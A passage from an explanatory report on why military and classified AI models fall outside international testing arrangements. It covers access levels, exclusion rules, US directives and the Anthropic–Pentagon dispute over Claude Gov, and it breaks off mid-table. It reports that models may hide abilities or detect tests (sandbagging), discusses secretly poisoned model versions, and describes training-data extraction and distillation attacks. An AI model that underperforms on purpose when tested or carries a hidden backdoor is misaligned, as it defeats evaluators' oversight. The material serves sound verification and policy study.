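# Exclusion of military and classified AI systems from model access arrangements

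## What model access means and what an exclusion leaves out

A model access arrangement is an agreement that lets an outside body, usually another state or its testing institute, examine an AI model. The examiners give the model questions and tasks, or inspect its internal workings, to learn whether it could help someone do things like break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. Most arrangements cover models that companies sell. They tend to omit models that armed forces and intelligence agencies run, because a clause excludes them or because nobody proposed including them. Such a clause or practice is an exclusion, and an agreement that grants testing rights only for commercial and other non-military models is a civilian-only agreement.

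In the United States, a small Commerce Department centre, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), does the testing. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the centre's field as "commercial AI systems". Foreign testers depend on the US government's goodwill as well as the companies'. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a Telegraph report, the Trump administration had asked American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, then reversed itself in October 2026. Both the American and British arrangements concern models that companies make and intend to sell.

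### Weights, access and testing

Current AI models consist mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without asking anyone, train it further, or remove its safeguards. The weights are stored as files that can be copied, so the same model can run in a company's data centre and an army's at the same time. Most leading American developers keep their weights on servers they control and let customers send requests, while makers of open-weight models publish the files.

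*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system, which combines the model with its interface, data feeds and safety filters. It notes that one model can underlie many systems with different risks. An army that adopts a commercial model can change the weights, the surrounding system, or both. The adapted model may behave quite differently from the product on sale.

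*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access to a model, roughly as follows. With black-box access, examiners send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, and may include permission to train the model further on the examiners' own data. White-box access gives examiners full access to the internals, including the gradients, which training uses to adjust the weights. Each level includes the ones before it, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026), which adds that outsiders often get only black-box access, and only at the developer's discretion.

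The terms for levels of model access do not have settled meanings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean having the logs, prompts and tool records of a model in use but not seeing its internals. If a treaty promised grey-box access without defining the term, readers would disagree about what it promised.

Deeper access matters because a model has far more possible inputs than anyone can try, and an examiner who can only ask questions may miss an ability that a little further training would bring out. Deeper access also carries a risk. Charnock and colleagues point out that examiners can use word probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. A company can weigh that as a commercial risk, but if a defence ministry has trained its model on secret material, the same access could expose that material too.

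Pre-deployment testing examines a model before its release, while the developer can still fix or withhold it. Testers set tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software, and score the results. NIST reports that developers frequently give the American centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers don't mistake a refusal for an inability. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Testers often have little time. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, had about a week.

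A foreign government cannot count on reading the results, either. The American centre, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that in August the White House had settled the details of voluntary tests of hacking ability. The framework was still unpublished a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A state that wants to know what another country's commercial models can do therefore has good reason to ask for access of its own.

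### Four ways to draw the line

An exclusion needs a rule for what falls outside the agreement. Drafters can define it by owner, excluding every copy the government holds; by purpose, excluding military use; by version, excluding particular versions of a model; or by location, excluding whatever runs in a place such as a classified data centre.

The choice of rule matters a great deal for a model that a company sells and an army also runs, but hardly at all for a chatbot that only civilians use or a missile-guidance program that only an army has. Suppose a company sells a model called Heron. The army uses it in several ways, and has trained one copy further on secret data and named the result Heron-D. The version rule in this example excludes Heron-D by name.

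| Copy or use of Heron | By owner (government-held) | By purpose (military use) | By model (Heron-D) | By facility (classified data centre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company sells Heron to the public from its own servers | Testable | Testable | Testable | Testable |
| Army planners use that public service to route supply convoys | Testable | Excluded | Testable | Testable |
| An army hospital runs the army's own unaltered copy in a rented commercial data centre, to draft letters to patients | Excluded | Testable | Testable | Testable |
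| Company staff run a company-owned copy in a classified data centre for air-defence planners | Testable | Excluded | Testable | Excluded |
| The army runs Heron-D in a classified data centre to select targets | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The rules agree about the public service and about Heron-D. Everything in between depends on the drafting, and each rule hides something different.

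A purpose rule limits what testers can learn about a model's use more than what they can learn about the model itself. Testers can still examine the version of Heron that the convoy planners use, because the same version is sold to the public, but they learn nothing about what the planners do with it. An owner rule prevents testers from examining the hospital's copy. They lose little if that copy is unaltered, but they have no way to confirm that it is.

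Naming versions gives the narrowest exclusion, but also the one that goes out of date most easily. When the army trains a Heron-E, the parties must either open it to testing or add it to the list. To exclude a model, the state must also admit that it exists, which some ministries will not want to do. A facility rule is simple to apply because the facility's boundary is visible, but it covers whatever the state puts inside, including a purely commercial model. Read literally, it would even cover a commercial model that testers had taken into a secure room to examine, and the American centre's agreements do provide for testing in classified environments. Real exclusions often combine rules. The US legal category of national security systems, for example, combines ownership and purpose.

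The same difficulties arise with Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced in August 2025 that Venado was running OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3, which OpenAI also sold to the public. Venado was used for research on materials, disease treatment and the energy grid in its first year, before the laboratory moved it to the classified network. Under a facility rule, that move would have taken the computer outside an access agreement. Venado's new tasks include studying ageing plutonium, which would probably count as military under a purpose rule, and work on guardrails against biological threats, which could be classed as military or civilian. Drafters of an owner rule would have to decide whether a government "holds" a model that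 a company built but that runs on the government's computer.

### A floor without a ceiling

Whatever rule the drafters choose, some models end up where testers can reach them and others may not. Take a single ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and score it from 0 to 100. Write C_civ for the ability of the best model open to testing and C_ex for that of the best excluded model. If a country's capability is that of its best model, wherever that model sits, then

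C = max(C_civ, C_ex).

Because C is the larger of C_civ and C_ex, testing that establishes C_civ proves that C is at least C_civ. It sets no upper limit on C, because C_ex could have any value. In the invented scores below, testers examine the same civilian model and get the same result in each case.

| Best civilian model | Best excluded model | Country's true capability, C | What civilian testing proves |
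|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 40 | 62 | C is at least 62 |
| 62 | 75 | 75 | C is at least 62 |
| 62 | 95 | 95 | C is at least 62 |

One civilian model is enough to prove a lower-bound claim, which is that a state has at least a certain capability. An absence claim, which is that the state has no model above a certain capability or none of a forbidden kind, requires evidence about every model the state has, including any it has withheld.

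Under an agreement that covers only civilian models, testing can prove that a government has broken a capability limit but not that it has complied. Suppose two governments promise to hold no model that scores above 70. If one government's best civilian model scores 78, it has broken its promise, whatever models its military has. If its best civilian model scores 62, it may have kept its promise, or its military may have a model that scores 95. Civilian testing also cannot show which country has the stronger model. If their best civilian models score 62 and 55, either country could have the stronger model once military systems are counted.

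The discussion so far has assumed, generously, that testers can measure C_civ exactly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that behavioural tests give only lower bounds on capability, even for the model tested, because a better method may always draw out more. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws of a certain type in a standard set. When other researchers gave the same model better software tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several.

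The example matters for exclusion because an excluded model with the same weights as the commercial product could far exceed the score testers recorded if it had better tools and more patient users.

A model may also hide abilities during testing. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a one-sided limit on what an examiner can learn from behaviour. If a model cannot tell two inputs apart, it must treat them alike, and an examiner who can tell them apart will catch this by testing that pair. But a model that draws finer distinctions than its examiner can ignore some of them and answer as a weaker model would, and if the imitation is exact, no test of behaviour will expose it. The proof shows that this is possible in principle, though a given model may not do it. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that models have become more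 likely to distinguish tests from real use, and warns that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

If T is the score that testers record, then T ≤ C_civ ≤ C. Testers can also overrate a model, and a sound lower bound has to allow for that. Deeper access, more time and better methods can narrow the gap between T and C_civ, but not the gap between C_civ and C. Even white-box access to every commercial model in a country, with no time limit, would reveal nothing about C_ex.

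*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between checking that a state's declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and checking that it has no undeclared uses. Civilian testing is part of the first task, but a claim that something is absent requires both. Exclusions complicate this division because an excluded data centre may not be secret. The other side may know where it is and have satellite images of it, yet have no right to ask what runs inside.

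An exclusion also makes concealment less expensive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) plans for governments that might spend billions of dollars to secretly evade inspection. Under a broad enough exclusion, a government could keep its strongest model away from testers by moving it into the exempt category, without breaking any rule.

An upper bound on C requires an upper bound U on C_ex. C then lies between C_civ and the larger of C_civ and U. If C_civ is 62 and U is 80, the country's capability is between 62 and 80, which is informative but does not show that the country has kept to a limit of 70. If U is 50, C is exactly 62. Because T is only a lower bound, an actual absence claim would also need an upper bound for the civilian models.

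U could come from three sources. The excluded side may have too few resources, especially advanced chips, to train or run a model beyond a certain strength. Inspectors may be able to examine it using methods that protect its secrets. Or there may be good reason to think that military and intelligence models trail commercial ones, in which case C_ex is no greater than C_civ and the best civilian model is also the country's best.

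## US directives on national-security AI, 2024 to 2026

Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have both set rules for the AI that the US armed forces and intelligence agencies use, and much of what they ordered is public. Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024. Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026, three days after he signed Executive Order 14409 on testing commercial models. Although none of these texts is an offer to another state, they matter for access agreements because a government is unlikely to let foreign testers see more than it shows its own civilian testers.

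### NSM-25 and its companion framework

NSM-25 (White House, 2024) divided the testing of AI models between the civilian AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, and several security agencies. The institute led voluntary, unclassified tests of companies' models for abilities such as hacking, helping to make biological or chemical weapons, and acting without human direction. Biden gave it 180 days to pursue pre-release tests of at least two leading models.

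Agencies that already held the relevant secrets were responsible for the classified tests. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether a model could speed up cyberattacks. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, was to seek the ability to run similar tests for nuclear and radiological risks, in facilities that could handle classified threat information. It had to finish a first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it. It was to test the model as delivered and, where appropriate, after further training that might bring out more ability.

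The security agencies owed the civilian institute their results within 30 days, but only as far as the rules on classified information allowed.

All these tests concerned what a criminal or a hostile state might do with a company's model. Biden gave the civilian institute no role in judging whether a model was fit for the government's own secret work. Any agency considering a model for national-security use did its own evaluation. A foreign institute that worked with the American one would therefore have had a partner with no mandate to examine military models. The closest exception was the NNSA's testing site, which Biden wanted to be able to receive the government's own models as well as companies', though this would still have meant one part of the government testing another's model.

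A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set rules for using AI as part of a national security system. All other federal uses of AI fell under a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets rules for agencies. Which rules applied therefore depended on how an agency used a model. The same commercial model would fall under the memorandum if a tax office used it to answer letters, and under the framework if an intelligence agency built it into a system for sorting intercepted messages.

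The framework barred agencies from removing humans from decisions critical to the president's use of nuclear weapons, and it required realistic testing before any "high-impact" use of AI. Where practicable, a reviewer not directly involved in developing the system also had to evaluate it, but that reviewer reported to the agency's own AI board. Just Security, a legal journal, observed that NSM-25 did not appear to provide for external oversight, since agencies had to report to the president and his national security adviser but not to Congress. It added that close allies, too, should try to understand how the government was carrying out the memorandum.

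Biden told the Defense Department to study joint development and shared use of AI with selected allies, including ways to test jointly developed systems at suitable levels of classification. This testing would have covered systems the allies had helped to build, and would not have given them a right to inspect systems the United States had built alone.

### NSPM-11, clause by clause

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 and its associated guidance. Trump complained mainly that earlier rules had slowed the armed forces' adoption of AI, and most of the memorandum's clauses are about getting advanced models to them quickly. Several clauses also affect what an outsider could learn.

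The clause on adaptation directs agencies to start from commercial or open-source models and fit them to their tasks. Where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, agencies may use a customised model or build one themselves, and they should share it across the "national security enterprise" where possible. That enterprise consists of the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national-security role. An outside tester who examines the commercial product learns a good deal about the government's unaltered copies, less about adapted models, and nothing about models the government built from scratch. The published text does not require anyone to tell outsiders which models are unaltered, adapted or built from scratch.

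The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, block, disable, degrade or materially alter a system that American forces depend on. This requirement followed a dispute in which Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of its models. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year.

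This bar on vendors could also cause the military's copy of a model to differ from the public one. A company can update its public product at any time, but it needs approval to change the military's copy. Testers who examine the current public version may therefore be describing a model that the military does not yet use, or safeguards that it never accepted.

Trump gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to write a separate policy for governing AI in national security systems. The policy was to be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies. A classified annex was due on the same date. Biden's memorandum also had a classified annex, so under both presidents a foreign government could read only some of the rules and could not check whether anyone followed them.

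The same deadline applied to a computing plan, which was to include a range for testing AI in national-security uses and high-security AI data centres able to run "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". Under a facility rule, such sites would be excluded, and their size would help determine how capable an excluded model could be.

By 3 October, the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs were to begin exchanging data and models across their separately secured networks. A model adapted by one agency could then spread to several others, which might each adapt it again, so a treaty's list of excluded versions would go out of date even faster.

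The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence also had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI, "at appropriate classification levels", for review and, where appropriate, publication. If they publish some of these methods, foreign governments will be able to judge how carefully the United States tests its military models, but won't see the results.

Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, disagree about how much policy changed between Biden and Trump. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, contrasts Biden's use of a civilian standards body with Trump's decision to bring testing "in-house". Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change. Horowitz has the better case on outside access, because Biden had already kept the civilian institute away from military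 uses and sent the most sensitive tests of commercial models to the NSA and the NNSA. The public text of NSPM-11 does drop Biden's plan to develop AI jointly with allies. It mentions allies only when it calls for a strategy to engage them and share findings about foreign AI. It also directs the intelligence agencies to make foreign AI a priority for collection. The administration evidently means to learn about other countries' models by spying on them, and it proposes no exchange of inspections.

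NSPM-11 also contains some evidence on whether military models trail commercial ones. In it, Trump ordered a review of purchasing rules to close a "capability gap" between the models open to the public and those open to national-security staff. The White House therefore believed in mid-2026 that many of its own officials were working with weaker models than ordinary customers could buy. Nguyen goes further, describing the government as dependent on a technology it cannot replicate. Both points support the idea that C_ex, the ability of the best excluded model, is no greater than C_civ. But the clause concerns the models available to staff in general, and a single secret programme could have a much stronger one. The review was also meant to close the gap, so this evidence should weaken with time.

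### What counts as a national security system

US law defines a national security system in 44 U.S.C. 3552, a statute on the security of government information systems. The definition covers a system that an agency, or a contractor acting for it, uses for intelligence, for codes and code-breaking related to national security, for commanding military forces, or as an integral part of a weapon. It also covers systems critical to the direct fulfilment of military or intelligence missions, except those for routine business such as payroll and logistics. Any system that the government protects at all times as classified is included too.

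The army hospital in the earlier example used its own copy of the Heron model to draft letters to patients. That looks like routine business, so the hospital's system would probably fall outside the definition. If the army moved the same software onto a classified network, it would fall inside, whatever the letters were about. The definition therefore depends partly on what a system is used for and partly on where it runs.

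Trump's later directive on cybersecurity, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*, defines "national security systems" more broadly. It adds systems run by or for the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies if compromising them would have a debilitating effect on those agencies' missions. A hospital system could conceivably qualify if enough soldiers' medical records depended on it. A treaty that excluded "national security systems" would have to specify which definition applied.

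The boundary can be unclear inside the government too. In NSPM-12, Trump set up a working group to determine which systems in civilian agencies are national security systems. He also told every agency to keep an inventory of such systems, update it every year and make it available to the NSA. In principle, a government could base a declaration to a treaty partner on an inventory like this, but the inventory would list information systems, and one model can run in dozens of them.

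The National Security Agency (NSA) may examine a national security system for weaknesses only after notifying the chief information officer of the agency that owns it. The NSA may also make agreements with foreign governments about national security systems, in coordination with the affected agencies. This authority lets allies cooperate with the NSA on security but gives them no right to examine any system.

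### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns models that companies develop, but Trump gave security agencies the leading role in testing them. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The government may therefore see a model well before the public does. The order states that it does not give the government power to require a licence.

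The Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the order does not define a covered frontier model. It warned that the scheme could miss important models if large developers declined to take part or officials drew the criteria narrowly. It also noted that a government creates a target for spies when it gathers sensitive details of many companies' models in one place.

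The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes having federally funded research centres with security clearances check the work. The NSA also hacks foreign targets, so it might want to use the hacking ability it measures in a model. The order calls for protections on how the government uses the models it receives, but leaves the details to a framework that the White House has kept secret.

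How voluntary the access is remains in dispute. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to the administration, points to events soon after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that saw this might well feel it had little choice about granting access.

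Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the administration chose not to release it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would learn the details, and allies would have to guess at them. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), several senators asked for an unclassified explanation, with a classified annex if necessary. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

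The lawsuit has produced little. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, replying for itself and three other bodies, withheld all 30 records it had found (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*). One was a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged internal advice. It remains unclear, among other things, whether the framework bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

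Under the order, companies give the government access to their models. Neither the order nor the public text of NSPM-11 gives another state any right to examine a model that the US government holds.

The order also extends secrecy to test results for civilian models. A covered frontier model is a commercial product that a foreign institute might be free to test, but the institute would not know the model's score on the NSA's benchmark or how close it came to the threshold. An access agreement covering every commercial model in the United States could therefore still exclude the most informative test results.

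### Why a state would shield its models

The US documents describe several dangers that would count against letting a rival examine a military model. They present these dangers as risks for the government to manage in its own use of AI. A reader can easily infer that they are also reasons to refuse foreign inspectors, but the documents do not state this.

The most obvious danger is that a model will leak classified data. In NSM-25 the White House warned that an AI system may reveal parts of its training data, by accident or because someone manipulates it. Language models memorise some of the text they train on. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by generating large amounts of text and picking out passages to which the model gave suspiciously high probability. An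 attacker can start with only black-box access, but the word probabilities that come with grey-box access make it much easier to tell a memorised passage from an invented one.

An agency can avoid part of this problem by keeping secrets out of the model's weights. It can store classified documents in a separate database and have an ordinary commercial model read them only when a question requires them. An inspector could then examine the weights without learning any secrets, as long as the inspector had no access to the database or the logs.

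NSM-25 also warns that foreign states may try to undermine the accuracy of American systems or extract sensitive information from them. An examiner with black-box access can look for failures by trial and error. White-box access supplies the gradients, which an attacker can use to calculate inputs that make the model fail. The concern is weaker for a commercial model that the army has not changed, because a rival can already look for flaws in the public version.

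Access also creates a risk that the model will be copied. Biden's memorandum classed weights among the "critical technical artifacts" that would make a model's abilities much cheaper for others to reproduce. An inspector with full white-box access may be able to take a working copy unless the host controls the room and the equipment. Black-box access carries the risk of a slower form of copying called distillation, in which a rival collects a great many of the model's answers and trains its own model to imitate them. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered agencies to help companies defend against distillation.

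Trump argued most forcefully for freedom of action, although he aimed the argument at vendors and adversaries. The threat to that freedom comes from inspectors' powers, and the depth of their access hardly matters. Even a black-box test would give foreigners a say over a military operation if inspectors could suspend a model after a bad result, whereas commanders would be free to carry on if inspectors had white-box access but could only write a report. Read literally, the clause would not stop Washington from giving the power to suspend a model to an ally or an international agency, since neither is a company or an adversary, but it is hard to imagine an American president doing so.

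The directives only partly explain why test questions are kept secret. Biden wanted the NNSA to be able to use classified threat information in its tests, and he called for safeguards to keep tests for biological and chemical threats from being mistaken for weapons development. The executive order classifies the hacking benchmark without explaining why, but a likely reason is that the questions would show which attacks an intelligence agency fears, and perhaps which ones it can carry out. Inspectors testing a foreign model would face the same risk. If the model runs on the host's computers, the host can record every question, even when the inspectors have only black-box access. A state that demands to test a rival's models may therefore have to reveal some of its own secrets to that rival.

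Two further reasons do not appear in the public texts and have to be inferred. One is that testing reveals a model's capabilities and limits. If inspectors learn that an army's model identifies vehicles well in daylight but poorly in snow, they also learn when to move their own vehicles. Black-box access is enough to reveal this, and a published table of scores might be too. Grey-box access that includes permission to train the model further would also show what the army could make the model do with a little more work.

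The other inferred reason is that uncertainty about a state's military AI can deter rivals. If a rival overestimates that AI, the state gains from keeping testers away, because a single reliable score would end the advantage. A state with a very strong model might want its rival to know the score, but the rival could then prepare defences. If only strong states opened their models to testers, refusing would begin to look like a sign of weakness. A rule that excludes every state's military models prevents that inference.

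### The trade-off between transparency and security

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman gave a general account of this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Two rivals could both save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, yet such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to each side's need to monitor the other. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same information can help the inspecting state attack or coerce it.

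The argument reduces to a simple condition. Let a be the least transparency that would assure the inspecting state, and s the most that the inspected state can allow without endangering itself. An agreement is possible only if

a ≤ s.

Coe and Vaynman argue that verifying compliance with an arms control agreement has usually required more transparency than a state could allow without endangering its security. Their cases are Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. By their count, these arms races account for almost 40% of all global arming over two centuries. In Iraq, inspectors free to search anywhere for weapons could also learn how to find and strike the country's leaders.

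The argument applies strongly to an agreement that limits what military models can do. Suppose that two states promise to hold no model above a certain level of hacking ability. To check a military model, inspectors must measure how well it hacks, which the military wants to keep secret. With a more thorough test, inspectors get better evidence of compliance, but the rival also learns more about the weapon. A limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, would create less of a conflict. Inspectors could check it largely by counting chips and recording how long they ran, which would reveal the size of a military programme but little about what its models can do. Such a limit is weak because a modest amount of extra training can sometimes add a dangerous ability without adding much to the total.

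The differences between AI and the weapons in Coe and Vaynman's cases move s in both directions. Anyone who obtains a model's weights has the model itself, whereas an inspector cannot leave with a missile. Classified data that leaks from a model also cannot be made secret again. But an army may be able to retrain or replace a model within months, so knowledge of its flaws can go out of date much faster than knowledge of a missile silo's location.

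The trade-off also supports some exclusions much less than others. A rival can already buy access to a commercial model, so testing the army's unaltered copy would pose little risk as long as inspectors did not see the army's prompts and data. The case for exclusion is far stronger for models that hold classified data or that the government has adapted or built for secret work. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning therefore does not justify excluding every model the armed forces run. A narrower exclusion would require a way to confirm which copies are unaltered.

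## Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks

Anthropic sells its model Claude to the public, and from 2024 American defence and intelligence agencies also used it, partly on classified networks. In 2026 the company and the Pentagon had a dispute over what the military could do with it. The lawsuits that followed made public an unusual amount of detail about how a military copy of a commercial model differs from the version sold to the public. They also show how hard it would be for an access agreement to separate civilian AI from military AI.

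### How Claude entered military service

Claude reached the Pentagon through contractors. In November 2024 Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armies and spy agencies. Palantir built Claude into the software that analysts used on classified networks. By March 2025 the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national-security customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The public learned of them three months later from Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). At the time, only people working in classified environments could use the models.

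In July 2025 the Pentagon's chief AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company was to develop prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", that is, trained further on the Defense Department's own material. Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar agreements with the same ceiling.

A month later, according to the District Court, Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government. If so, a treaty that excluded Claude Gov by name as a military model would have excluded a model that was also available to Congress and the courts.

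By early 2026 Claude was reportedly the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

### The quarrel over "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human oversight, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before anyone could analyse so much personal data so quickly.

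Pentagon officials saw this as a private company claiming a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

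On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

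Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes. One concerns national security systems, the legal category described in the previous section, and the other is a broader 2018 procurement law. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. On 4 March, however, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract to say "I think we are very close here."

### What the courts decided

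Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation under the narrower statute. On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

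On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, and that the company did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, 2026). The designation under the 2018 law was still in force, and the appeals court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September.

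On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

The Pentagon began moving to other suppliers without waiting for the courts. Michael said in June that the move was about two-thirds complete and that OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were going onto classified networks, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Military offices and contractors had until 29 September to remove Anthropic's software. An access agreement written in January that listed the Pentagon's main classified model would have been out of date by the autumn.

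The most useful part of the litigation for access agreements concerns who controls a model after delivery. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could do neither. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see the prompts, change the weights or switch the model off. The weights do not change by themselves, and an update requires training a new model and replacing the old one.

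The government then changed its argument. Its lawyers said that the real danger was a "poisoned" new version, which Anthropic might secretly train to misbehave. Lin was unconvinced, since the Pentagon tests every new model before using it and any software supplier could attempt the same thing. The appeals court's majority took the danger more seriously. It reasoned that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" and therefore depends on whoever trains the next version, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive sabotage and not at a supplier's open insistence on its terms. (NSPM-11, issued in June, addressed the same worry by barring vendors from altering military systems without approval.)

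The military's copy of Claude was therefore separate from the public product once Anthropic had delivered it, but new military versions still came from Anthropic's models. A foreign institute that gains access through Anthropic can examine those models, but it cannot learn how the military uses Claude, because Anthropic does not know.

In their argument about poisoning, the government's lawyers maintained that a hidden change to Claude might escape notice, even though the Pentagon can test its own copy for as long as it likes. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the Pentagon cannot rule out hidden behaviour in the copy it runs, a foreign tester who can only send questions to the public version is even less likely to do so.

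### How the classified version can differ from the public one

A military version of a commercial model can differ from the public one in at least six ways. Court records and Anthropic's announcements document some of these differences for Claude Gov, and the others are only possible. Most of the technical detail comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public-sector business, which the government did not dispute.

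| Difference | Public evidence for Claude Gov | Would testing the public version reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Documented: fewer refusals, weaker monitoring and looser terms of use | No, but tests with safeguards removed would show what the public model can do without them |
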